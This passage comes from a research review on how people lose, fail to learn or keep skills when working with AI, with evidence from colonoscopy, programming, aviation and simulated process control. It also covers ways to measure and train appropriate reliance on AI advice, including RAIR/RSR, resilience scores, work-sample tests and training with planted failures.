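|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

*In Poland, the last two columns cover the same three months. In Norway, the phases followed one another.*

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group, but this doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The AI didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may have paid little attention to it and had little reason to lose skill. The margin of error also allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI did help the inexperienced doctors, but they did their last unaided colonoscopies an average of about 17 months after their first, and ordinary learning over that time could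 have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline might occur only while doctors still use AI for some patients, and disappear after they stop. Okumura and colleagues (2025) report evidence against this in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. Half of the examination units at one centre had AI for three years, and detection did not decline in the 2,356 colonoscopies analysed from the units without it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

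The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. That evidence is a good reason for hospitals to track how well doctors work without AI, but it isn't enough to predict how much skill doctors may lose.

### Losing a skill, never learning it, or learning it wrong

*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* distinguishes deskilling, when people lose a skill, from "never-skilling", when trainees don't develop one because the AI does the work, and "mis-skilling", when people learn the AI's mistakes. A refresher course might restore a skill, but only in people who once had it.

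One of the clearer examples of skill loss comes from a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, which wasn't AI, for more than a decade. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that when the system was taken away, researchers found the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Forgetting is a more plausible explanation for them than for the Polish doctors, because the accountants had gone years without practice.

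The evidence on learning is stronger because researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and hadn't completed the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, reports that the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a developer needs to check an AI's work.

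Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers' screens and identified six ways of using the assistant. In three of them, people stayed mentally engaged, for example by asking for explanations, and average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. Averages for the other three ranged from 24% to 39%. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so the better learners may have been the ones who asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a few months on the job.

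*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a larger trial in which Bastani and colleagues randomly varied whether about 1,000 high-school students practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that offered hints instead of solutions, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but those students then scored 17% lower than the group without AI on an exam they took unaided. The hints version raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm in the exam. Fan also reviews a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised people's unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later.

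*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people did worse on their own, and gave up more readily, after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI help. That is hardly long enough to lose an ability, so they had more likely got used to an easier way of working, as the Polish doctors may have done.

Experience with AI may affect strong and weak learners differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people who practised on a competitive programming site between 2018 and 2025. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two major programming competitions. The competitions may select for people who use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practice. If so, a hospital can't assume that a way of using AI that works for its best trainees will work for the rest.

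Mis-skilling may be the hardest of the three to notice. Suppose a trainee radiologist learns alongside a program that overlooks small fractures, and comes to think of those scans as normal. She will agree with the program when it misses one, so comparing its answers with her own won't reveal the error. A colleague who trained with the same program won't notice it either. They need the correct diagnosis from another source, such as a later scan.

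Good work done with AI doesn't show that a person has any of these abilities. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people did systematically better while using AI than they did afterwards without it. A manager who looks only at finished work could fail to notice that someone lacks these abilities until the AI fails.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

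Losing touch with work that a machine does may help explain the lumberjack effect described earlier. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments and provided the main evidence for that effect. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the system worked, but made performance worse when it failed. This decline was most likely when the system went beyond analysing the situation and began to select what to do, as a chatbot does when it writes a treatment plan.

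Experiments differ on whether people who have used the most automated aids cope worse without them. When Manzey and colleagues made their students in Berlin return to manual work, only those who had used the most automated aid, which also carried out the repairs, had difficulties. In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, with a similar simulation, people with the most automated aid coped better after it failed completely, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. The groups had worked under different time pressure, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that what people do with the time an aid saves them may matter as much as how much the aid does.

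Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict what happens in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simpler tasks. In 2020 they reported that professional operators in realistic plant simulators did not show the expected trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure.

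Wickens had already defended the trade-off against another critic, David Kaber, in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He and his colleagues replied to Jamieson and Skraaning that the simulator study was not a proper test, partly because it lacked a measure of routine performance and might have included too few operators to detect an effect.

A small study that finds no effect can't overturn 18 experiments, but Jamieson and Skraaning are right that students learning a new task may not behave like professionals. The results may also be compatible. Plant operators practise regularly in simulators, and if more automation does them little harm, that practice could be the reason. This would fit Bainbridge's argument, which predicted trouble where people got no practice. Experiments lasting a few hours can show that people lose track of a situation, but not that they lose a skill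 over several years.

### Staying in practice

Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer than medicine. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, after flight data showed an increase in handling errors. However, the thinking skills needed for manual flight may fade more than handling does. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

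If doctors are similar, a hospital should worry more about whether a surgeon can still diagnose a patient than about whether she can still tie a knot. Surgeons should then practice diagnosis as well as procedures. Simulators can provide some of this practice, especially for rare emergencies.

Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly propose that doctors do some routine work or simulation with the AI off. Unaided work with real patients can harm them, however. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in 39.5% of patients with AI and 31.9% before they had it, so 100 unaided colonoscopies could mean about eight fewer patients with a polyp found. The experienced doctors did no better with AI, so their unaided sessions would do patients little harm. Unaided practice may therefore harm patients most when it is done by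 the people who most need to learn, which is a reason to supervise it closely or use simulators.

Turning the AI off some of the time may not be enough to preserve people's skills. The Polish doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without it, and if the AI did cause the fall in detection, this unaided work didn't prevent it. They may have lacked feedback on what they missed, which Bainbridge considered essential to learning. A clinic could record unaided examinations and run the AI on the recordings to show doctors what they missed.

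For other decisions, the doctor can record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. Every case then gives her some practice and an answer to compare with the AI's. This takes time, and it won't work in a colonoscopy if the AI marks the screen while the doctor is looking. It may also do little for her skill if she types a careless guess because she knows the AI will give an answer. In Bastani's trial, students kept their ability when the AI left them to work out the solution. This gives some indirect support for recording a judgement first, but those students got hints and didn't have to commit to an answer beforehand.

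It is harder to know how much practice is enough. None of the colonoscopy studies compared different amounts, so they don't show whether doctors need an unaided day every week or every month. Clinics could adjust the amount by watching unaided detection rates, but one doctor does too few colonoscopies for this to reveal a decline quickly. An ideal observer would need about 500 unaided colonoscopies to be confident that a doctor's rate had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%, by the formula used earlier for declines in an AI's accuracy. The Polish doctors averaged 34 in three months, so reaching 500 would take more than three years. Clinics would detect a decline sooner by pooling doctors' results or testing everyone on the same set of recorded examinations.

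### Skills people can afford to lose

Some skills may not be worth the effort of keeping. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their way, as Lenharo notes, and most drivers accept this. Van de Sande and colleagues call a similar change in medicine "skill reallocation". If an AI reliably spots polyps, doctors can give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is missing, impaired or misleading.

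People can safely give up a skill if they have a fallback that doesn't depend on it. Bainbridge's example is a plant that can shut itself down simply and cheaply, so nobody has to control it by hand. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, so someone or something must keep flying it. When a process can fail within seconds, even a skilled operator has no time to help. She concluded that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

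In medicine, whether staff need to be able to decide without the AI depends on how long the patient can wait. If the AI in a colonoscopy clinic stops working, the clinic can postpone routine examinations. A hospital ward can't delay treating sepsis, so it needs nurses and doctors who can recognise it without an alert.

Postponing procedures helps only if someone knows that the AI has failed. If the AI keeps running but misses more polyps than before, the clinic sees no reason to postpone them. It needs an independent check, such as having doctors who have kept their unaided skill re-examine a sample of patients, or running a second program that makes different mistakes. Only some doctors need to keep that skill for these checks.

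A few skilled people may be enough to notice that an AI has failed but too few to do its work. Suppose an AI allows five radiologists to do work that once took ten, and the hospital doesn't replace the five who leave. If the AI becomes unusable, the remaining five can read only half the scans, even if they have kept up their skills.

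## Measuring how well people adapt

A doctor's everyday results show how well she works with an AI that functions properly. To find out how she would cope if the AI got worse, a hospital could ask her, give her a laboratory test, or watch what she does when an AI gives her bad advice. Asking is quick and cheap, but watching comes much closer to measuring the behaviour the hospital needs to know about.

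### Asking people

The I-ADAPT-M is a questionnaire based on Ployhart and Bliese's trait theory. People use a five-point scale to rate how much they agree with 55 statements about their usual behavior. The statements cover the eight kinds of adaptation described earlier, so a hospital assessing how well a doctor might adapt to working with AI would learn more from her scores on uncertainty and learning than from her total.

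Dennis and Vander Wal's Cognitive Flexibility Inventory (2010) is shorter and focuses more on thinking. Some of its 20 statements are about seeing several explanations for a situation, and others are about feeling able to control difficult ones. Dennis and Vander Wal designed it with therapy in mind, specifically therapy in which patients learn to replace unhelpful thoughts with more balanced ones.

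A high score on either questionnaire means that someone rated herself higher than other people rated themselves. The scores are fairly stable. People who took the Cognitive Flexibility Inventory twice, seven weeks apart, got results that correlated at about 0.81. If scores typically vary by 15 points between people (one standard deviation), the usual error in one person's score is

15 × √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 6.5 points

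so two doctors who score ten points apart may not really differ.

Stable scores can still be a poor guide to behaviour. Stasielowicz found that people's ratings of their own adaptability didn't match how they adapted on a task. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI did follow its recommendations more often (r = 0.425), but their reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they did so. The correlation also doesn't show whether they followed the right recommendations.

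It may be more useful to compare what people say they did with what they actually did. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who judged more accurately how much they had relied on the AI accepted less wrong advice (r = −0.44). Both measures came from the same task, so the correlation doesn't show that self-knowledge protected them.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should have. Twenty of them also collected ratings such as trust or confidence. The review concludes that these ratings don't necessarily show whether people can rely on an AI appropriately.

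### Sorting cards

The best-known laboratory test of flexibility is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. A person matches cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols, and has to work out the matching rule, such as matching by colour, while the tester says only "right" or "wrong". After ten correct cards in a row, the rule changes without warning. The main score is how often the person keeps sorting by the old rule.

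Unlike the usual task-switching tests, this one requires people to discover for themselves that the rule has changed. This is easy because the feedback is always accurate and the rule has no exceptions, so one unexpected "wrong" is nearly enough to prove a change. When an AI already makes occasional errors, a single error is very weak evidence that something has changed.

Clinicians mostly use card sorting to examine people with brain injuries or illnesses. Healthy professionals make few errors of this kind, so their scores are close together and chance can easily change how they rank. Retesting is also a problem because anyone who has seen one unannounced change will expect another. A very poor score might be a reason for concern about a pilot, but a good score is little evidence that she would notice an AI drifting.

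The task-change experiments described earlier come closer to real work, but researchers who want to measure reliance also have to include an AI's advice.

### Before and after advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed having people answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again. The two answers yield a pair of measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

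RAIR = initial errors corrected after right advice / all initial errors that met right advice

RSR = right answers kept against wrong advice / all right answers that met wrong advice

Both leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. If a doctor and an AI both say that a bone is broken, her final answer doesn't show whether she relied on the AI or on herself. The acceptance and correction rates in Cohen and colleagues' experiment don't fully separate the two, because they include some answers that people would have given anyway.

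Suppose a doctor gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, an AI gets 80 right, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 56 questions and both are wrong on 6. Only the AI is right on 24, and only the doctor is right on 14. Her results with the AI depend on how she resolves these 38 disagreements.

| What she does when they disagree | RAIR | RSR | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses the advice | 0 of 24 (0%) | 14 of 14 (100%) | 70 |
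| Always follows it | 24 of 24 (100%) | 0 of 14 (0%) | 80 |
| Tosses a coin | 12 of 24 (50%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 75 |
| Judges each case with some success | 18 of 24 (75%) | 11 of 14 (79%) | 85 |

The doctor who always refuses the AI's advice gets a perfect score for resisting wrong advice (RSR) and a zero for accepting correct advice (RAIR). A hospital that measured only RSR would rank her first, although she gets the fewest answers right.

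In the first three rows, the two percentages add up to 100. This happens whenever someone switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. A sum well above 100, like the 154 in the last row, means she can tell good advice from bad.

Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using reviews chosen so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Without explanations, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two figures add up to only slightly more than 100%, so people were mostly reluctant to change their minds. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR was 39% and RSR was 69%. The sum of 108% suggests that people had a little ability to tell right advice from wrong, but their final answers were still not significantly more accurate than their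 first ones.

Researchers who report only one of these measures can mistake a trade-off for an improvement. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed important features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. A combined score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers caution against concluding that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, because the explanations' effect on whether people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

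Asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice may also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who had already judged whether two faces matched were confident when they rejected wrong advice, but when they accepted right advice they were no more confident than when they made mistakes. The researchers conclude that people are considerably sceptical of advice that contradicts a judgement they have already formed. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own judgement first. A doctor whose AI marks the screen while she is looking may resist its advice less than these experiments suggest.

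Twenty of the 22 also tested people without relevant expertise, and few followed how reliance developed over time. Researchers usually average RAIR and RSR over a whole session, so someone who relied on the AI sensibly throughout could get the same scores as someone who trusted it too much early on and too little later.

### Following a person through a change

Biswas and colleagues tracked how reliance develops by recording what people believed about the AI after every answer. Researchers can also infer these beliefs from people's choices. *Learning to Trust* (2026) models how people turn an AI's stated confidence into an expectation that it is right. People began by assuming that the AI was right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence. The model matched 75% of their decisions and estimated separately how much they learned from the AI's right and wrong answers. It also distinguished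 people who learned how much to trust the stated confidence from people who didn't.

A decision to stop using the AI is easier to observe. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in nine teams with AI teammates. On some questions an AI could answer for its team without asking, and a wrong answer could cost the team points and its chance to try again. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. The researchers compared each muting decision with the moment a team would have chosen if it had known all the questions and what the AI would do.

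Teams muted too late 73% of the time and too early 18% of the time. Still, eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have without muting, and they captured 79% of the greatest possible gain. Some delay is unavoidable, because a team has to see some errors before it has any reason to mute. It would be fairer to compare the teams with an ideal observer who sees only what they saw.

### The Resilience Stress Test

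In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) proposes a score called the Resilience Stress Test, which measures how much of a person's performance remains when an AI gets worse. Liu tries it on public data from five earlier experiments with 1,074 people.

*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the clearest case, a chess experiment in which 100 people who knew the rules each solved 30 puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion, made a final move, and then learned whether that move was advantageous. For half of the players, the AI suggested the best move 80% of the time in the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time in the last ten. Otherwise it suggested the seventh-best move, which was always bad. For the other half, the AI started at 20% and improved to 80%.

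Liu divides accuracy after the change by accuracy before it, subtracts the result from 1 to get the loss, and averages the losses. A stretch in which someone does better than before counts as no loss. The score is 1 minus the average loss. For the players whose AI got worse, it works out like this:

| Puzzles | Final moves that were good | Share of earlier accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 (before) | .696 | 1 | 0 |
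| 21–25 (after) | .208 | .208 / .696 = .299 | .701 |
| 26–30 (after) | .328 | .328 / .696 = .471 | .529 |

score = 1 − (.701 + .529) / 2 = .385

The players kept about 39% of their earlier performance and recovered a little towards the end. Of the 48 whose earlier accuracy was high enough for the ratio to be meaningful, only four returned to at least 90% of it in the last five puzzles. The moves they chose before seeing the AI's suggestions showed no comparable drop in accuracy, so the decline came from how they used the advice. The score depends on the baseline, and rises to .443 if Liu counts all of the first 20 puzzles as the period before the change.

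The score's main weakness is that its baseline was measured while players had a good AI helping them. When the AI gets worse, they lose that help, so the score records a loss even if they respond perfectly. Suppose three players can each find a good move on their own 40% of the time.

| Player | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Score | Good moves in 30 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 80% | 20% | .25 | 18 |
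| Never uses the AI | 40% | 40% | 1.00 | 12 |
| Follows the AI until it fails, then ignores it | 80% | 40% | .50 | 20 |

The third player adapts as well as anyone could by ignoring the AI and makes more good moves than any other player, but gets half the score of the player who never used the AI. Liu recognises that refusing all advice can look like resilience and asks researchers to also report performance with good advice. This would show that the second player only looked resilient, but it wouldn't give the third player credit for doing the right thing.

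So we can't tell whether .385 is a poor score without knowing how well these players did alone. Their average accuracy after the change was about 27%. If they could find a good move unaided 27% of the time, they did as well as if they had ignored the AI from the moment it got worse. If they could do so 50% of the time, ignoring it would have given them a score of .72. The public data include every player's unaided moves, so researchers can make this comparison. A better measure would subtract each player's unaided accuracy from their final accuracy, separately for the periods before and after the change. That would show how much the AI helped while it was good and how much it hurt once it was bad.

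Some of the early loss was also unavoidable. By the earlier formula for detecting a decline, an ideal observer who learned whether each suggestion was good would need about three puzzles to reach odds of 10 to 1 that the AI's rate of good suggestions had fallen from 80% to 20%, and about six to reach 100 to 1. The players had less information, because the feedback was about their own final moves. The first window of five puzzles therefore mostly covers the time when nobody could have been sure of the decline, and the second is a better measure of adaptation. But ten puzzles would be far too few to test how people respond to a smaller decline, such as from 95% to 80%.

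### When only some advice is wrong

Most experiments don't change the AI partway through. For these experiments, Liu looks only at the questions the AI got wrong and compares people's accuracy before and after they saw its advice.

| Task | People | Right before wrong advice | Right after it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% | −17.2 |
| Dermatology | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% | −7.1 |
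| Planning trips | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% | −1.6 |

This version avoids the problem with the chess score because its baseline is people's unaided accuracy on the same questions. That makes a considerable difference in trip planning, where people's final accuracy against wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task. Their first answers had varied in much the same way, and once Liu took this into account, complexity no longer clearly made people more vulnerable to a bad AI. A hospital that compared only its departments' final results could blame the AI for cases that were difficult to begin with.

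The dermatology participants had an average of 15.5 years' experience and lost much less accuracy than the people judging art. They may simply have ignored more advice. When the AI was right, they corrected 10% of their initial errors, compared with 31% in the art task. RSR was 85% in dermatology and 67% in art, so the two measures add up to about 95 and 97. By this rough check, neither group was better than chance at telling right advice from wrong. However, the AI may have made its errors on harder questions, which would make people look less discerning than they were.

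People who refuse AI advice indiscriminately also lose the benefit of good advice. In the art results, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). Better self-knowledge doesn't necessarily help people handle wrong advice. In the fifth experiment, a tutorial on logical reasoning made people's assessments of themselves more accurate but didn't improve their answers after wrong advice.

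These measures work for groups but not for individuals. Each person in the art and dermatology experiments met only five wrong recommendations. For someone who should get about half of them right, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5) ≈ 0.22

so a measured score of 60% is compatible with almost any true ability. Suppose one dermatologist would get 60% of such cases right in the long run and another 40%. On a five-case test, the weaker one would tie with or beat the stronger one 37% of the time. To reduce the standard error to 0.05, each would need about 100 cases with wrong advice. The average for all 223 dermatology participants is much more precise, with a standard error of about 0.015. Liu says that future studies will need more such cases per person to find out how reliable individual scores are.

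### Readiness and work samples

Employers usually want to know whether someone is ready to work with a particular system. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes measuring this from records of how people interact with an AI, instead of from the AI's accuracy or people's trust in it. The measures would cover outcomes, reliance, signs of danger and learning over time. Hospitals already have some of these records, such as which alerts doctors override. But these records rarely include what a doctor thought before seeing the advice, so hospitals usually can't use them to calculate RAIR or RSR.

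*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) suggests a Human Readiness Level for the operators and commanders who will use an AI system, alongside ratings of the technology itself. The paper compares this to aviation, where pilots must qualify on a new system before they use it. It acknowledges that judging people's readiness can be subjective, and that people often can't become fully ready until close to deployment because they need the actual system or a realistic simulator to train on.

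A work-sample test has candidates do a piece of the job itself. If they can use an AI during the test, it may do the work for them. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, call the chance of passing a task by the best low-effort method, such as pasting it into the AI and sending back the reply, its AI floor. They work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of this kind. If c is the floor and F is the chance that a candidate can do the human part of the task, then

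chance of passing = c + (1 − c) × F

With a floor of 50%, a candidate who can't do the human part at all still passes half the time, and one who can do it 40% of the time passes 70% of the time. For a candidate whose skill matches the difficulty of the tasks, a test with a floor of c needs (1 + c) / (1 − c) times as many tasks to be as precise as one with no floor. A floor of 50% triples the number of tasks needed.

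Test designers can estimate the floor before any candidate takes the test by having the AI do the task repeatedly and counting how often it succeeds. If the AI fails every time, they need 29 attempts to show with 95% confidence that the floor is below 10%. Five attempts would show only that it is below 45%. The floor can also change unexpectedly. In nine out of ten runs of one task, the AI left in a fault that a careful person would remove. After the designers added six facts that made no difference to the human part of the task, the AI left the fault in only four runs out of ten.

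Peh and colleagues found that many familiar ways to make a task harder no longer work. Their AI noticed conflicting figures in the materials in all ten runs. When it had both a draft and its source, it corrected every error in the draft. To test whether people check the AI's work, they first told the AI to state a falsehood, but it refused. They therefore have software insert errors after the AI has written its draft.

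Assessors score checking by how many errors a candidate corrects and how many true statements she changes. Suppose a draft contains 5 false statements and 15 true ones. A candidate who changes 4 of the false statements and 12 of the true ones has caught 80% of the errors, but she has also changed 80% of the true statements, so she can't tell true statements from false ones. A candidate who changes 4 false statements and only 3 true ones is much better at checking. After handing in their work, candidates answer questions about it without the AI, because someone who can't explain a report can't correct or defend it.

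The evidence so far comes from simulated candidates. When an AI completed test tasks by simple copying, it reached the passing standard in one of 155 runs. Peh and colleagues say they still need to compare results with supervisors' judgements of real work, set the pass mark with an expert panel and check that the test is fair to people from different language backgrounds. The test is also limited as a measure of adaptability because every candidate works with the same fixed model, which doesn't get worse during the test.

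### What a fair certificate would need

A certification test could combine these approaches. Candidates would work through realistic cases from their own field, answering each one before seeing the AI's answer. At some point, the AI would change without warning. The candidates' first answers would provide the unaided baseline that the chess score lacks.

The AI shouldn't get worse for every candidate, because candidates who knew this would happen could pass by becoming suspicious halfway through. For some it should stay the same or improve, as it did for half of the chess players, and for others its errors should move to a different kind of case. Examiners would then also see who abandons a good AI for no reason.

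Candidates also need a fair chance to notice the change. A test that never reveals the right answers may mostly measure how well they know the subject. If the test reveals some answers, examiners can calculate how soon an ideal observer with the same information would have detected the change, and mark candidates against that standard.

Getting enough cases is a harder problem. Suppose a doctor passes by keeping at least four of five right answers when the AI gives wrong advice. A good doctor who keeps 80% of such answers in the long run would fail 26% of the time, and a weak one who keeps 50% would pass 19% of the time. With 40 such cases and a pass mark of 27, both error rates fall to about 2%. But a case counts towards the 40 only if the doctor starts out right and the AI is wrong. If she is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and their errors are unrelated, she would need about 286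 cases in all. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she would need more than 1,100.

Examiners can shorten the test by making the AI wrong more often, but candidates will then soon learn to distrust it, unlike a doctor whose AI has been right for months. Each candidate can also experience a first failure only once per test, and a single yes-or-no result is far too little to certify her on. A hospital can still learn how its staff as a whole respond to a first failure by testing many of them once each.

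A certificate of adaptability may not stay valid for long. The supplier of a language model may replace it within months, and Peh and colleagues treat any change of model as a new version of their test and re-estimate the floor of every task. Retesting the staff each time would be expensive and would mainly show that they had got used to the latest model. A hospital that wants to certify adaptability should test candidates on at least one system they have never used.

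## Training with failures and surprises

People often miss an aid's first failure because nothing in their experience has led them to expect one. It may therefore help to let them meet failures in training, where mistakes do no harm. Ordinary practice with a good aid may not provide any. If an aid is right 99% of the time and its errors are unrelated, the chance that a trainee sees no failure in 100 cases is

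0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

so in a class of 100, about 37 people would finish the course without having met one. At 99.9% reliability, about 90 would. To give each trainee a 95% chance of meeting at least one failure of the 99% aid, the course would need about 300 cases.

Trainees are even less likely to see any particular kind of failure. Suppose four in five of the aid's errors are false alarms and one in five is a missed patient. Then 82% of trainees would see no missed patient in 100 cases, and the course would need about 1,500 cases to give each trainee a 95% chance of seeing one. Even then, some would see a missed patient without noticing the error. Trainers who want everyone to experience such a failure therefore need to plant failures in the cases and tell trainees afterwards where they were.

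### Being warned and finding out

Telling people that an aid sometimes fails would be quicker than letting them experience its failures in training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared the two approaches in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, using a version of the spacecraft life-support simulation from the other Berlin experiments. They analysed the results of 23 engineering students, who first spent a day learning to find faults by hand. On another day, the students practised for an hour with an aid that sounded an alarm for each fault and diagnosed it. The test was a further 100 minutes of work with the aid.

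The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For about half of them, the aid also stayed silent during two of the ten practice faults. To make sure these students noticed, the researchers had them write down every fault they found and gave them feedback after each 20 minutes of practice.

In the test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the 10th and 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th and last.

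| What happened in the test | Students who were only warned | Students who had also experienced misses |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

These percentages come from very few people (18% is two students out of 11), but the difference at the first miss is too large to attribute to chance. By the second miss, the groups did equally well. The students who had only been warned apparently learned from one failure in the test what the others had learned in practice. This delay hardly matters in a simulation, but on a ward the first missed alarm could leave someone with sepsis untreated for hours.

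A general warning leaves out how often the aid fails and what a failure looks like. It didn't substantially help in Stasielowicz's bank experiment either. A more specific warning, such as that the aid sometimes doesn't report a leaking valve, might have worked better in Berlin too, but Bahner and colleagues didn't try one.

Experience may also have helped simply because students who saw the aid miss two faults out of ten had good reason to think it was a poor one. Between alarms they opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the other group, which is sensible if one fault in five goes unannounced. If an aid in a real control room missed one fault in a thousand, that much checking would take time from other work, and operators would probably cut it back after some quiet months. The experiment shows that experiencing failures changes what people do that same day, but not whether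 the change would last through a long run of good performance by the aid.

### Protection against the failure people practised

At the end of the test, 17 of the 23 students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, in almost equal shares from the two groups, even though the aid had already missed two faults in the same session. Practice with misses had taught them to look for faults when the aid reported none, but not to question the diagnoses it gave.

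The students' clicks fit this explanation. During the first nine faults, both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis. Students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of those readings, while students who followed it had opened 49%. How closely students watched the system between alarms made no detectable difference to whether they caught the wrong diagnosis.

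Bahner and colleagues explain that an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, with 24 people, had found the reverse pattern. Trainees who received wrong diagnoses from the aid during practice later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they didn't monitor more while the aid was silent.

Experiencing a failure in training helps a good deal when the test failure is of the same kind. In the experiment with 88 students described earlier, one wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of a session made students much less likely to follow another at the end. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, also found that the early failure sharply lowered students' trust in the aid. Trust recovered slowly while the aid was right, but never reached the level of students who had seen no failure. None of the 22 students tested after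 about half an hour followed the second wrong diagnosis, while two of the 22 tested after about two hours did. The protection may have been fading, but a difference of two people can easily arise by chance.

All these tests took place within hours of the failure. In a later experiment, researchers trained 45 people for three and a half hours and tested them a week afterwards. During training the automation had either worked perfectly, given wrong diagnoses or missed faults, and in the test everyone faced both a wrong diagnosis and a missed fault. People who had trained with missed faults were still very prone to follow the wrong diagnosis. The differences in trust that people brought from training disappeared during the test, which suggests that a few hours with a system can override what a course has taught about it.

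*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Manzey co-wrote that review and also worked on the Berlin experiments, so he can't have overlooked them. The experiments are consistent with the review if "prevent" means eliminate. They show that the right experience can make one kind of error much rarer for a while, but not that any course makes people immune. The 74% who followed the wrong diagnosis despite warnings, practice and two recent misses are good evidence for the review's pessimistic conclusion. A hospital that plans a course should expect fewer errors of the kinds it covers, but should still assume that some staff will make them.

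Bahner and colleagues see the narrowness of the effect as partly beneficial. The students' trust had the functional specificity that Lee and See described, which keeps people from rejecting good diagnoses because of a bad alarm. Bahner and colleagues conclude that a course should include failures of every function the aid has.

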